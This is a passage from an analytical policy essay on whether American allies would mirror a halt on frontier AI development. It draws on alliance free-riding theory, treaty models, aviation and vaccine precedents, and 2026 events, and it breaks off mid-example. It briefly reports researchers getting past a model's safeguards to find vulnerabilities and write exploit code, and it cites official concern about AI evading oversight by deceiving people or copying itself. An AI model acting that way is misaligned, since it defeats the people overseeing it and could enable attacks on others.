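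If this is right, larger allies should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this using 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product, Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between size and share was a statistically significant 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, the second-highest share. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a national purpose as well as the alliance's.

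Each NATO member paid a negotiated percentage of every addition to pipelines, supply depots and other shared facilities. The correlation between a member's size and the share of its income that it paid for these facilities was −0.54, so smaller members tended to pay a larger share. This was partly because continental European countries hosted the facilities and eventually owned them. The cost-sharing rule probably mattered too, because a small ally that paid its percentage also benefited from what the others paid.

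In a halt, the United States would be the larger ally. Olson and Zeckhauser thought it pointless to lecture small allies about fairness, since their low contributions follow from their interests. They also argued that the larger ally is in a weak bargaining position, because it would lose most by carrying out a threat to withdraw its own contribution. An American threat to resume training would be more believable than a threat to disarm, since many American firms would welcome it. But the threat would also make allies wonder whether Washington had ever believed in the danger.

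Extreme danger may reduce free-riding. Olson and Zeckhauser cite Britain, which kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even though growing American forces gave it free protection. Hirshleifer similarly explains that people behave unselfishly in disasters because survival may depend on each person doing their part. Allies would therefore probably be more willing to mirror a halt ordered after a visible disaster than one based on a forecast.

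Later studies of alliances disagree. Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, found that the relationship between size and defence burden had weakened until it was no longer significant. He attributed this to private military aims in Greece, Turkey and Portugal and to closer cooperation among the other European members. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, again found clear evidence that small, poor allies exploited large, rich ones in 2011–2017.

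*Free-riding in alliances* points out that all such correlations share a weakness, because large countries have wider military interests and might spend more even if nobody were free-riding. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that the economically smaller members free-ride.

A more direct test measures how much an ally cuts its own budget when the others raise theirs. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) estimates this for 27 NATO members, using data up to 2021. If all the other members permanently raise their spending by 1%, a member cuts its own by a cumulative 0.21–0.31% over 15 years. The immediate cut is only 0.016% in the data from 1975 onwards. NATO members therefore seem to free-ride, but partially and slowly.

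Free-riding would probably be worse in an AI halt than in a military alliance, because a Danish frigate defends Denmark first, whereas a Danish order to stop training AI models protects Denmark no more than it protects Chile. Free-riding also depends on whether the larger ally can shut others out of the benefit, according to Elias, who studied 144 American requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. Those allies free-rode 45% of the time, even though the United States had explicitly asked them to contribute. The United States could deny an ally its chips or models, but it couldn't exclude that ally from the safety created by its halt.

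### How many countries would stay in an agreement

Countries could agree to halt together. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled agreements that any country can join or leave and that no outside authority enforces. He concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource to be protected.

Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, includes an example in which ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut. Each gains 10 for every unit that any country cuts, and cutting q units costs it q²/8. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, the point at which another unit would cost it more than 10. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so each of k members cuts 40 × k units.

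| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

With two members, an outsider gets 4,600 and would get the same by joining, so Barrett assumes that it joins. With three members, an outsider gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out and the agreement stops at three. Total benefits rise from 38,000 to 57,200, far below the 200,000 that full cooperation would bring.

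Joining brings some benefit, because the existing members respond by cutting more. If there are already k members, the newcomer cuts an extra 40k units and the others together cut another 40k, which is worth 800k to the newcomer. But its costs rise by 200(k² + 2k). The gain exceeds the cost when k is 1 and equals it when k is 2. For larger k the cost is higher, because it grows with the square of k while the gain grows only in proportion to k.

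*Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) notes that the limit of three members is a standard result of the basic model. That result depends on the formulas for costs and benefits. With other formulas, Barrett gets agreements with anywhere from no members to every country. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others.

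In the 1994 model, large agreements can form when they add little to what countries would have done anyway. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites a 1988 American government estimate that the United States would gain benefits of $1,373bn at a cost of $21bn even if it carried out the treaty's terms alone. Small groups can achieve more. Only four countries signed the 1911 treaty that banned the hunting of fur seals at sea. After a violation, any of them could end the agreement, which would have left all four worse off.

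Several of Barrett's assumptions fail for AI:

- His countries are identical, whereas the United States and China have far more compute than anyone else. Under the sum rule, an agreement of three that included both could remove most of the danger.
- His benefits follow the sum rule. If the weakest-link rule applies, three members out of ten achieve nothing, but a country that would complete the agreement has a much stronger reason to join.
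- His countries can cut pollution by any amount, and each further cut costs more. A halt is closer to a yes-or-no decision, although a speed limit on AI development would resemble his model more closely.
- His outsiders gain only cleaner air. Outsiders to an AI halt may also win customers and catch up technically, so staying out is more tempting.
- His members can reward or punish others only by changing their own cuts. The United States could also withhold chips, and a treaty could say that nobody has to halt until enough countries have joined.

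Only the fourth of these differences clearly makes cooperation harder for AI than for pollution. The limit of three is therefore a poor forecast for an AI halt, but countries still have an incentive to let others join first.

### The military AI summit of February 2026

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" at a February 2026 summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI, because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the United States and China did not, Asia Financial reported.

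Brekelmans was worried about falling behind Russia and China, a concern closer to the competitive gain in G than to free-riding. His own country signed the declaration anyway, as did Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea, so American allies are willing to accept some principles on AI that the United States won't endorse. But the declaration was not binding, and they gave up little by signing it.

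Even so, support had fallen. Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits in 2023 and 2024. Several delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe for the hesitation in Spain. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, and a halt order would be far more concrete than anything in the declaration.

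## Different beliefs about the danger and different thresholds for acting

An ally with no AI firms to protect and no wish to free-ride could still refuse to mirror a halt because it thinks the danger is too small to justify one. In the mirroring condition, p is the ally's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The invented ally put p at 2%, which made mirroring worth €10bn against a cost of €20bn. If it put p at 0.2%, the benefit would be 0.002 × 0.05 × €10,000bn = €1bn, and the request would probably never reach the cabinet.

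Rearranging the condition gives the p above which an ally mirrors:

p > (G + K − R) ÷ (d × L)

For the invented ally, the p needed is €20bn ÷ (0.05 × €10,000bn) = 4%. The expected loss is then €400bn, which is the ally's threshold, or the level of expected danger at which it is willing to bear the cost of a halt. The p it needs depends heavily on the other terms.

| Change to the baseline | p above which the ally mirrors |
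|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The ally values its loss (L) at €5,000bn | 8% |
| The ally values its loss at €20,000bn | 2% |
| Its firms stand to gain €5bn (G) instead of €15bn | 2% |
| It runs the last remaining project, so d is 100% | 0.2% |

Two governments that disagree about a halt may have seen different evidence or drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. They may also agree on the probability of a catastrophe but differ in how much they would give up to avoid it. Identifying the reason for the disagreement is useful because better information helps only if the reluctant government lacks it.

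### Different estimates from the same evidence

Suppose two governments learn of an incident like the Hugging Face breach, and both judge it five times as likely in a world where continued development ends in catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, each multiplies its odds of catastrophe by five. A government that started at 1% ends at 4.8% and mirrors the halt, while one that started at 0.05% ends at 0.25% and refuses. Neither has made a mistake. To reach 4%, the sceptical government would need evidence about 83 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one.

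Forecasters also disagree about the danger of AI, even after long debate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) exchanged arguments for months. By the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate the subject for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both exercises took place well before the incidents of 2026, so the estimates may have changed since. But two months of debate barely changed the views of people who had volunteered to listen, so a few diplomatic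 meetings are unlikely to change allies' views much more.

Allied governments have the same scientific summary of the research, but it hasn't settled how great the danger is or when to act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with an expert panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations. It gives no agreed probability for a loss of control over AI because the experts disagree. It also describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose measures that prove useless, while those that wait for proof may be too late.

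Estimates from inside the industry can be much higher. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years. With p at 10%, mirroring would be worth €50bn to the invented ally, even at an L far too low for extinction. But such figures can't be used directly as p, because Hubinger's covers a decade, the tournament's runs to 2100, and p should cover any catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent, including ones that most people would survive.

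Ministries within a single government can also disagree about p. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that after Amodei called for pacing in September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of "fearmongering". Meanwhile, the head of China's Ministry of State Security was warning that AI could threaten the Communist Party. There is no reason to expect the ministries of an American ally to be more united.

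### Different evidence

Britain is the clearest case of a government that changed its estimate of the danger because it had new information. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged, in fairly mild terms, "risks to national security" from AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that on 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

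In the meantime, a cyberattack, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools, had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had also written to Burnham that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The institute believed, but was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

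Few allies have an institute that could write such a letter, and even the British one depends on the companies' goodwill. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The halting state is not necessarily better informed. The American equivalent has a budget of about $10m a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The American government may learn more through its intelligence agencies and its direct dealings with the laboratories, but allies can't check that information unless it is shared with them.

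In a joint letter before European Union leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, Estonia and Finland asked for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary had been more specific in October, asking for a team of independent evaluators with security clearance and a network of national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of its model.

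With that capacity, the EU could form its own view of p instead of relying on Washington's. But the Estonian and Finnish letter also called for investment in European frontier models, as an economic priority and a source of influence over AI's future. If the EU followed all of the letter's recommendations, it would be better at recognising a danger but would have more to lose by halting. Sharing test results or intelligence could narrow differences caused by missing information, but it would not persuade a government that has seen the results and doubts the halting state's motives.

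### The same estimate and a different willingness to pay

Governments that agree on p can still put very different values on L. Official values of a human life show how large the gap may be. The British Department for Transport values each death prevented by a road scheme at about £2m, while the US Department of Transportation uses more than $13m, roughly five times as much. If L consisted only of lost lives, a government that switched from the British figure to the American one would lower the p it needs from 4% to about 0.8% without changing its mind about AI. Whether to count deaths abroad, or people not yet born, could matter even more.

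Governments also differ in how they act on an uncertain estimate. Suppose the invented ally's advisers can say only that p is between 0.2% and 10%, so that mirroring is worth between €1bn and €50bn. A finance minister who wants proof of danger before giving up €20bn will look at the low end, while a security minister who wants proof of safety will look at the high end. The midpoint, 5.1%, narrowly justifies mirroring, but a cabinet does not have to use it.

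Budgets give a rough idea of what governments have been willing to pay so far. Britain's October budget gave an additional £120m to the AI Security Institute, £60m to a fund for British AI companies and £60m to contracts for using AI in areas such as the health service, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. It therefore gave as much to encouraging AI as it added for the institute that tests it. Burnham's office puts the total for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils at £500m. That is far below the €20bn that a halt would cost the hypothetical ally, but a government would pay more to stop an immediate danger than it spends on precautions.

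### Official positions and public opinion

The allies in the table have all agreed at some point that frontier AI could be dangerous, but their signatures on three international statements show less agreement about what to do.

| Country | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 (at launch) |
|---|---|---|---|
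| United Kingdom | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| France | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Germany | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Japan | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that governments in Seoul agreed that "severe risks could be posed" by AI able to help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised severe risks from AI that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The United States signed too. In Paris nine months later, about 60 countries endorsed a text on transparent and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The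 British government complained that the text did too little on national security, so its refusal doesn't suggest it thought AI was harmless.

The third statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, is the most relevant to a halt. It warns of "serious risks to safety and security" and asks for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". It doesn't specify those thresholds and isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also doesn't call outright for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The list of signatories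 has since grown from 22 to the leaders of more than 30 countries, ERR News' *Europe needs the ability to build AI power, not just buy it* reports, so a country that was absent at the launch may only have been slow to sign.

These signatures are a poor guide to p. Britain did not sign the last two statements but has since given the starkest warning of the six. The four guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt still don't include a pause. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI from bad actors. Germany's chancellor signed the September call, and in November his government presented its plan for three European frontier laboratories. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said after the Dublin summit that Europe had "no time to lose", by which he meant investing more and deciding faster, according to Boursorama (2026). The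 Seoul statement remains among the clearest official positions for Japan and South Korea, but it predates the incidents of 2026 by two years.

In late 2026 the British prime minister sounded more worried about AI than the American president, who had written that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. An American halt order would therefore mean a sharp change of mind in Washington, and allies would want to know what had caused it.

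Public opinion varies at least as much. A 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025 found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. Those concerns may be about jobs or fake videos, so the survey doesn't measure p, but a South Korean government would have to explain a halt to a public much less concerned than America's. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 37% trusted the United States, so American evidence may need a European endorsement before it persuades voters.

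### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators can't wait for agreement on p, so several laws use the amount of computing used to train a model as a proxy for danger. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. South Korea uses the same threshold for the safety duties in its AI law.

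European law begins to treat models as risky at a tenth of the computing power that California does. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months, so the two thresholds are closer in time than they look. Ten times the computing power also does not mean ten times the danger, because better methods let developers get more from the same amount. All these thresholds trigger duties to test and report, not a halt.

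These differences would still matter if an ally had to choose the scope of a matching order. An order covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations could stop the leading American developers while leaving most allied developers, which train smaller models, free to continue. An ally could mirror that order word for word and lose almost nothing, but it would also remove almost no danger. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more of the ally's companies, so both d and G would rise.

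### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Less than five months earlier, a Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Regulators everywhere knew of both crashes, but none yet had the flight-recorder data from the Ethiopian one.

China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, before any other major authority. It said that both crashes involved new aircraft that came down soon after take-off, and that it had zero tolerance for safety hazards. Indonesia followed the same day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, told other regulators that it was still airworthy.

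On 12 March Singapore, Australia and Britain stopped MAX flights. The British regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not have enough information from the flight recorder. France and Germany also stopped flights within hours, and by evening the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had suspended the aircraft across the EU. The FAA replied that its own review showed "no systemic performance issues" and that no foreign authority had given it data that would justify a grounding.

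Canada did not ground the MAX until the morning of 13 March, when its transport minister cited new satellite data suggesting that the two crashed aircraft had flown similar paths. The United States grounded it that afternoon, citing the refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

For the first two days, most regulators had nearly the same facts but differed over the burden of proof. The FAA wanted evidence of a fault before it stopped the flights, while the others would not let them continue without evidence that the plane was safe. American interests probably contributed, because Boeing and several of the airlines flying the MAX were American, but outsiders cannot separate their influence from that of the FAA's standard of proof. Later investigations found that faulty flight-control software had played a part in both crashes, so the regulators that acted early were right.

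### The AstraZeneca vaccine, March 2021

Two years later, European governments had to decide whether to keep using AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine after reports of blood clots. Austria withdrew a single batch on 7 March, and full suspensions followed.

| March 2021 | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Denmark suspends the vaccine, and Norway and Iceland follow | Reports of clots, including a death in Denmark |
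| 14 | Ireland and the Netherlands suspend it | Further reports from the Nordic countries |
| 15 | Germany suspends it, and France, Italy and Spain follow within hours | In Germany, seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million people vaccinated; elsewhere, precaution until the European regulator had reported |
| 18 | The European Medicines Agency (EMA) confirms its support for the vaccine | Benefits outweigh risks, although a link to very rare clots is possible |
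| 19 | Germany, France and Italy resume | The EMA's conclusion |

The EMA had advised countries throughout to keep using the vaccine. Britain never stopped, and its regulator said the available evidence did not suggest the vaccine was causing the clots. Belgium also carried on.

The evidence differed somewhat between countries. Germany had found seven cases of the brain clot among 1.6 million people, or about one in 230,000, while Britain had found five among 11 million, or one in 2.2 million. But France and Italy had no such cluster to explain the timing of their decisions. Nicola Magrini, who ran Italy's medicines agency, called the suspension a political choice and said Italy had made it because Germany, France and other countries had stopped.

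Britain also had more to lose from stopping, because AstraZeneca's was the main vaccine in its campaign, whereas most EU countries relied more on Pfizer's. Denmark dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether in April. Its health authority said that it basically agreed with the EMA about the risks, but its threshold for acting was different because Denmark had the epidemic under control and had other vaccines. It added that it would understand if countries in a different situation continued.

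### Whether an AI halt could spread as fast

In both cases, most of Europe stopped within days, without any pressure from the country that stopped first. To governments, stopping looked likely to cause little disruption. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service worldwide, and airlines could put passengers on other planes. Most of the vaccine suspensions looked likely to last a week or two. But if a government had carried on after its neighbours stopped, and another plane had crashed or another patient had died, the blame could have ended a minister's career.

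In the mirroring condition, blame for refusing reduces K, the net political cost of issuing the order. Suppose each country that has already halted reduces K by €1bn. The hypothetical ally falls €10bn short of meeting the condition, so it refuses until more than ten others have halted. If halting cost €10.5bn instead of €20bn, the ally would fall only €0.5bn short and would mirror the order once one other country had halted.

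Aircraft groundings and vaccine suspensions spread from country to country partly because of their low cost, and partly because each regulator could protect its own population whatever other countries did. Each country's own action removed nearly all of the danger to its people (d was close to 100%), so no country could free-ride on another's. When an ally halts its AI developers, most of the danger may remain, because it comes from developers elsewhere.

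Fear of blame may also discourage officials from ordering a halt. Everyone can see the victims of a plane crash, while passengers who have to rebook are soon forgotten. Before an AI catastrophe, the visible victims would be those of the halt, such as the staff of a national AI company that lost its customers. A serious accident that people could trace to a particular kind of model would reverse this and also raise p.

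The events of 2026 are only a partial test, since no government ordered a halt that others could have mirrored. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and the main joint response from allied leaders, the non-binding call of 21 September, came two months later. Burnham wants his compact signed in November 2027, though he has said the world cannot wait until then to act. Governments agreed to steps that required little of them, and even those took far longer than a grounding.

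Copying on the scale of March 2019 therefore seems plausible for a brief suspension of one named model after a visible accident, particularly among allies that only use the model and can switch to another. It seems unlikely for a six-month ban on training based on a forecast. Even allies that joined a halt quickly might soon abandon it. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccinations a day after the EMA's report, and allies that had halted AI mainly to avoid blame would probably restart just as readily once a body they trusted told them it was safe.

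## Suspicion that the halt protects the leader

An ally's trust in an American warning depends partly on why it thinks Washington issued it. A halt could prevent a disaster, but if every country joined, it would also keep American companies in the lead. Washington could therefore make the same request of its allies whether it feared a catastrophe or only wanted to protect its own companies.

In the catch-up example, a six-month American halt cut the follower's gap from eight months to two. If the follower's government mirrors the order, the gap stays at eight. Mirroring therefore preserves six months of lead that the Americans would otherwise have lost, whatever their reasons for halting.

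In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mixture of motives as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists less sincere, but an outsider who saw only the law couldn't tell which group was responsible for it.

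An opinion column in The Brussels Times interprets Amodei's call for pacing as protecting the leader. It accepts that the safety concerns are real, but argues that a slowdown confined to American laboratories would handicap them, while one that also bound China would keep the Americans ahead.

### The directive of June 2026

The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

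At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

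The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On the day of the directive, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of what it called a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

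Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its products back. But if the results are right, Washington had cut foreigners off from an ability they could get elsewhere, even from China, and an ally might well question the order's purpose.

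On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped the export licence requirement in exchange for Anthropic's promise to tell officials about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more coding requests that are harmless.

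Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An ally that suspected a commercial motive could cite this statement as support, although American officials use similar language about many things. Lutnick also warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change", according to the Tunisian site Noqta.

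Protecting American business is nevertheless an odd explanation for an order that deprived an American company of its two newest products. A domestic dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration is at least as plausible, and allied customers may not have been the target. Fortune saw the company's new willingness to cooperate as a sign that relations were improving. It also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and could not easily risk open hostility with a government able to turn off its models.

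### How Europe took it

The European Commission complained of unequal treatment, though it did not dispute that powerful models carry cybersecurity risks. Thomas Regnier, its spokesman for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He added that the episode further illustrated why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

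National politicians drew the same lesson. A few days later, France and Germany called for European sovereignty in AI at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). Researchers were more divided. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that American models could disappear at any time, "sometimes for opaque reasons", and that Europe needed capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports both views.

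The directive may also have made governments take the danger more seriously. In La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, said the directive had alerted governments around the world that AI was now powerful enough to produce cyberattacks. The directive could have both raised an ally's estimate of the danger (p) and lowered its trust in the country that issued it.

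None of this shows how allies would respond to a halt on development. The directive covered access to two finished models, not training. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown and that Anthropic chose to comply that way. Washington also asked nothing of allied governments, so they had no order to mirror.

The directive shows which American powers are easiest to use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Such controls restrict what foreigners can obtain. Even a government sincerely alarmed by Fable 5 might have had no equally quick way to stop Americans from using it, and so would have looked protectionist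 whatever it intended.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

European suspicion of American safety arguments predates the directive. On 10 June, two days before it, Arthur Mensch of Mistral accused OpenAI and Anthropic of the "marketing of fear" and said they wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up, as franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported.

The accusation spread after Amodei called for pacing in September. The fullest account is *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, a Reuters report of 18 September by Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026). Mistral told Reuters, "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position". Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called the American position "totally self-serving" and said its purpose was to keep customers dependent.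 The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, also saw self-interest in "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place".

Others objected to how the rules would be made. Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that leading developers could work together on safety. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said this amounted to regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. He said a handful of large companies would decide what counts as dangerous and choose the inspectors. In the longer German version of the story, stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch*, he calls this self-service with a safety label. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German start-up, feared that "arbitrary thresholds" would enforce a gap between the big laboratories and new entrants.

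Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, thought the debate irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up. He also suspected the Americans of an economic motive, because in his view they lacked the computing capacity to keep up their current pace and data centres were rapidly becoming more expensive. If he is right, a slowdown would have suited them even without foreign competitors.

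Opposition was partial. Clément Delangue, who runs the French-American company Hugging Face, wanted AI development to accelerate but endorsed Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. His support for inspections is unsurprising, since his company was the victim of the July breach. The German government rejected a stop to development but said it took the warnings "very seriously" and wanted international cooperation on effective oversight. Ursula von der Leyen backed pacing in her State of the Union speech on 16 September, according to The Brussels Times. Florence Loève, one of the Reuters reporters, said in Thanh Niên's *Vì sao châu Âu nghi ngờ lời kêu gọi giảm tốc độ* that some companies were much warier than others, and that some wanted regulation if it followed European standards.

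Mistral hardened its position at the end of September, when Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). Mensch has his own interests. Mistral came ninth and last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking of how AI companies manage risk, behind three Chinese companies. It replied that the method penalises open-weight models, which users can download and modify, because the businesses that deploy them are supposed to add their own safety controls. Tegmark said Mistral hadn't answered the institute's questionnaire. Anthropic came first in the ranking, so it would probably find strict safety rules cheaper to meet than Mistral would.

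### The reply that the authors would be bound too

Amodei's defenders can answer that his proposals would also restrict Anthropic. Anthropic's evaluators would be permanent, and a limit on the growth of capabilities would affect the most advanced laboratories first and might not affect Mistral for months.

A halt that binds every country equally still favors the leader, which keeps its rank while followers lose the chance to improve theirs.

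Whether a halt protects the leader depends largely on where the limit is set, and according to stol.it, nobody had made clear how capable a model must be before its development should slow. If everyone must stop where they are, the follower stays eight months behind for as long as the halt lasts. If the rule is instead that nobody may go beyond the leader's present level, the follower can work at full speed for eight months and catch up before the rule affects it.

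Such a ceiling would answer most of Lescure's objection. Allies would also give up little by mirroring it, because their firms could carry on catching up. But it would do nothing about models that are already dangerous at the present level, so it could let several more laboratories build a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The split among industry leaders is a little more evidence for this suspicion. According to The Brussels Times, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it. This roughly matches their companies' interests, since Meta has been trying to catch up and Nvidia sells chips to AI developers. Musk fits less well, because his company xAI isn't usually considered the leader.

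A government that calls for a halt for purely selfish reasons could still be right about the danger. An ally needs to decide how much the request should change its estimate of how likely the danger is. The motive matters only because a government protecting its companies would ask for a halt whether or not it had seen anything alarming.

### A signalling example

Suppose the invented ally has no information of its own when the United States asks it to mirror a halt. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the order is sincere. If the order is sincere, Washington has probably seen something worrying, and the ally would put p at 2.4%. If the order is protectionist, it is no evidence of danger, and the ally would put p at 0.2%.

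The ally then reads the terms to see whether the government ordering the halt binds its own laboratories or exempts them. The ally believes a sincere government would bind them with probability 0.9, and a protectionist one with probability 0.2.

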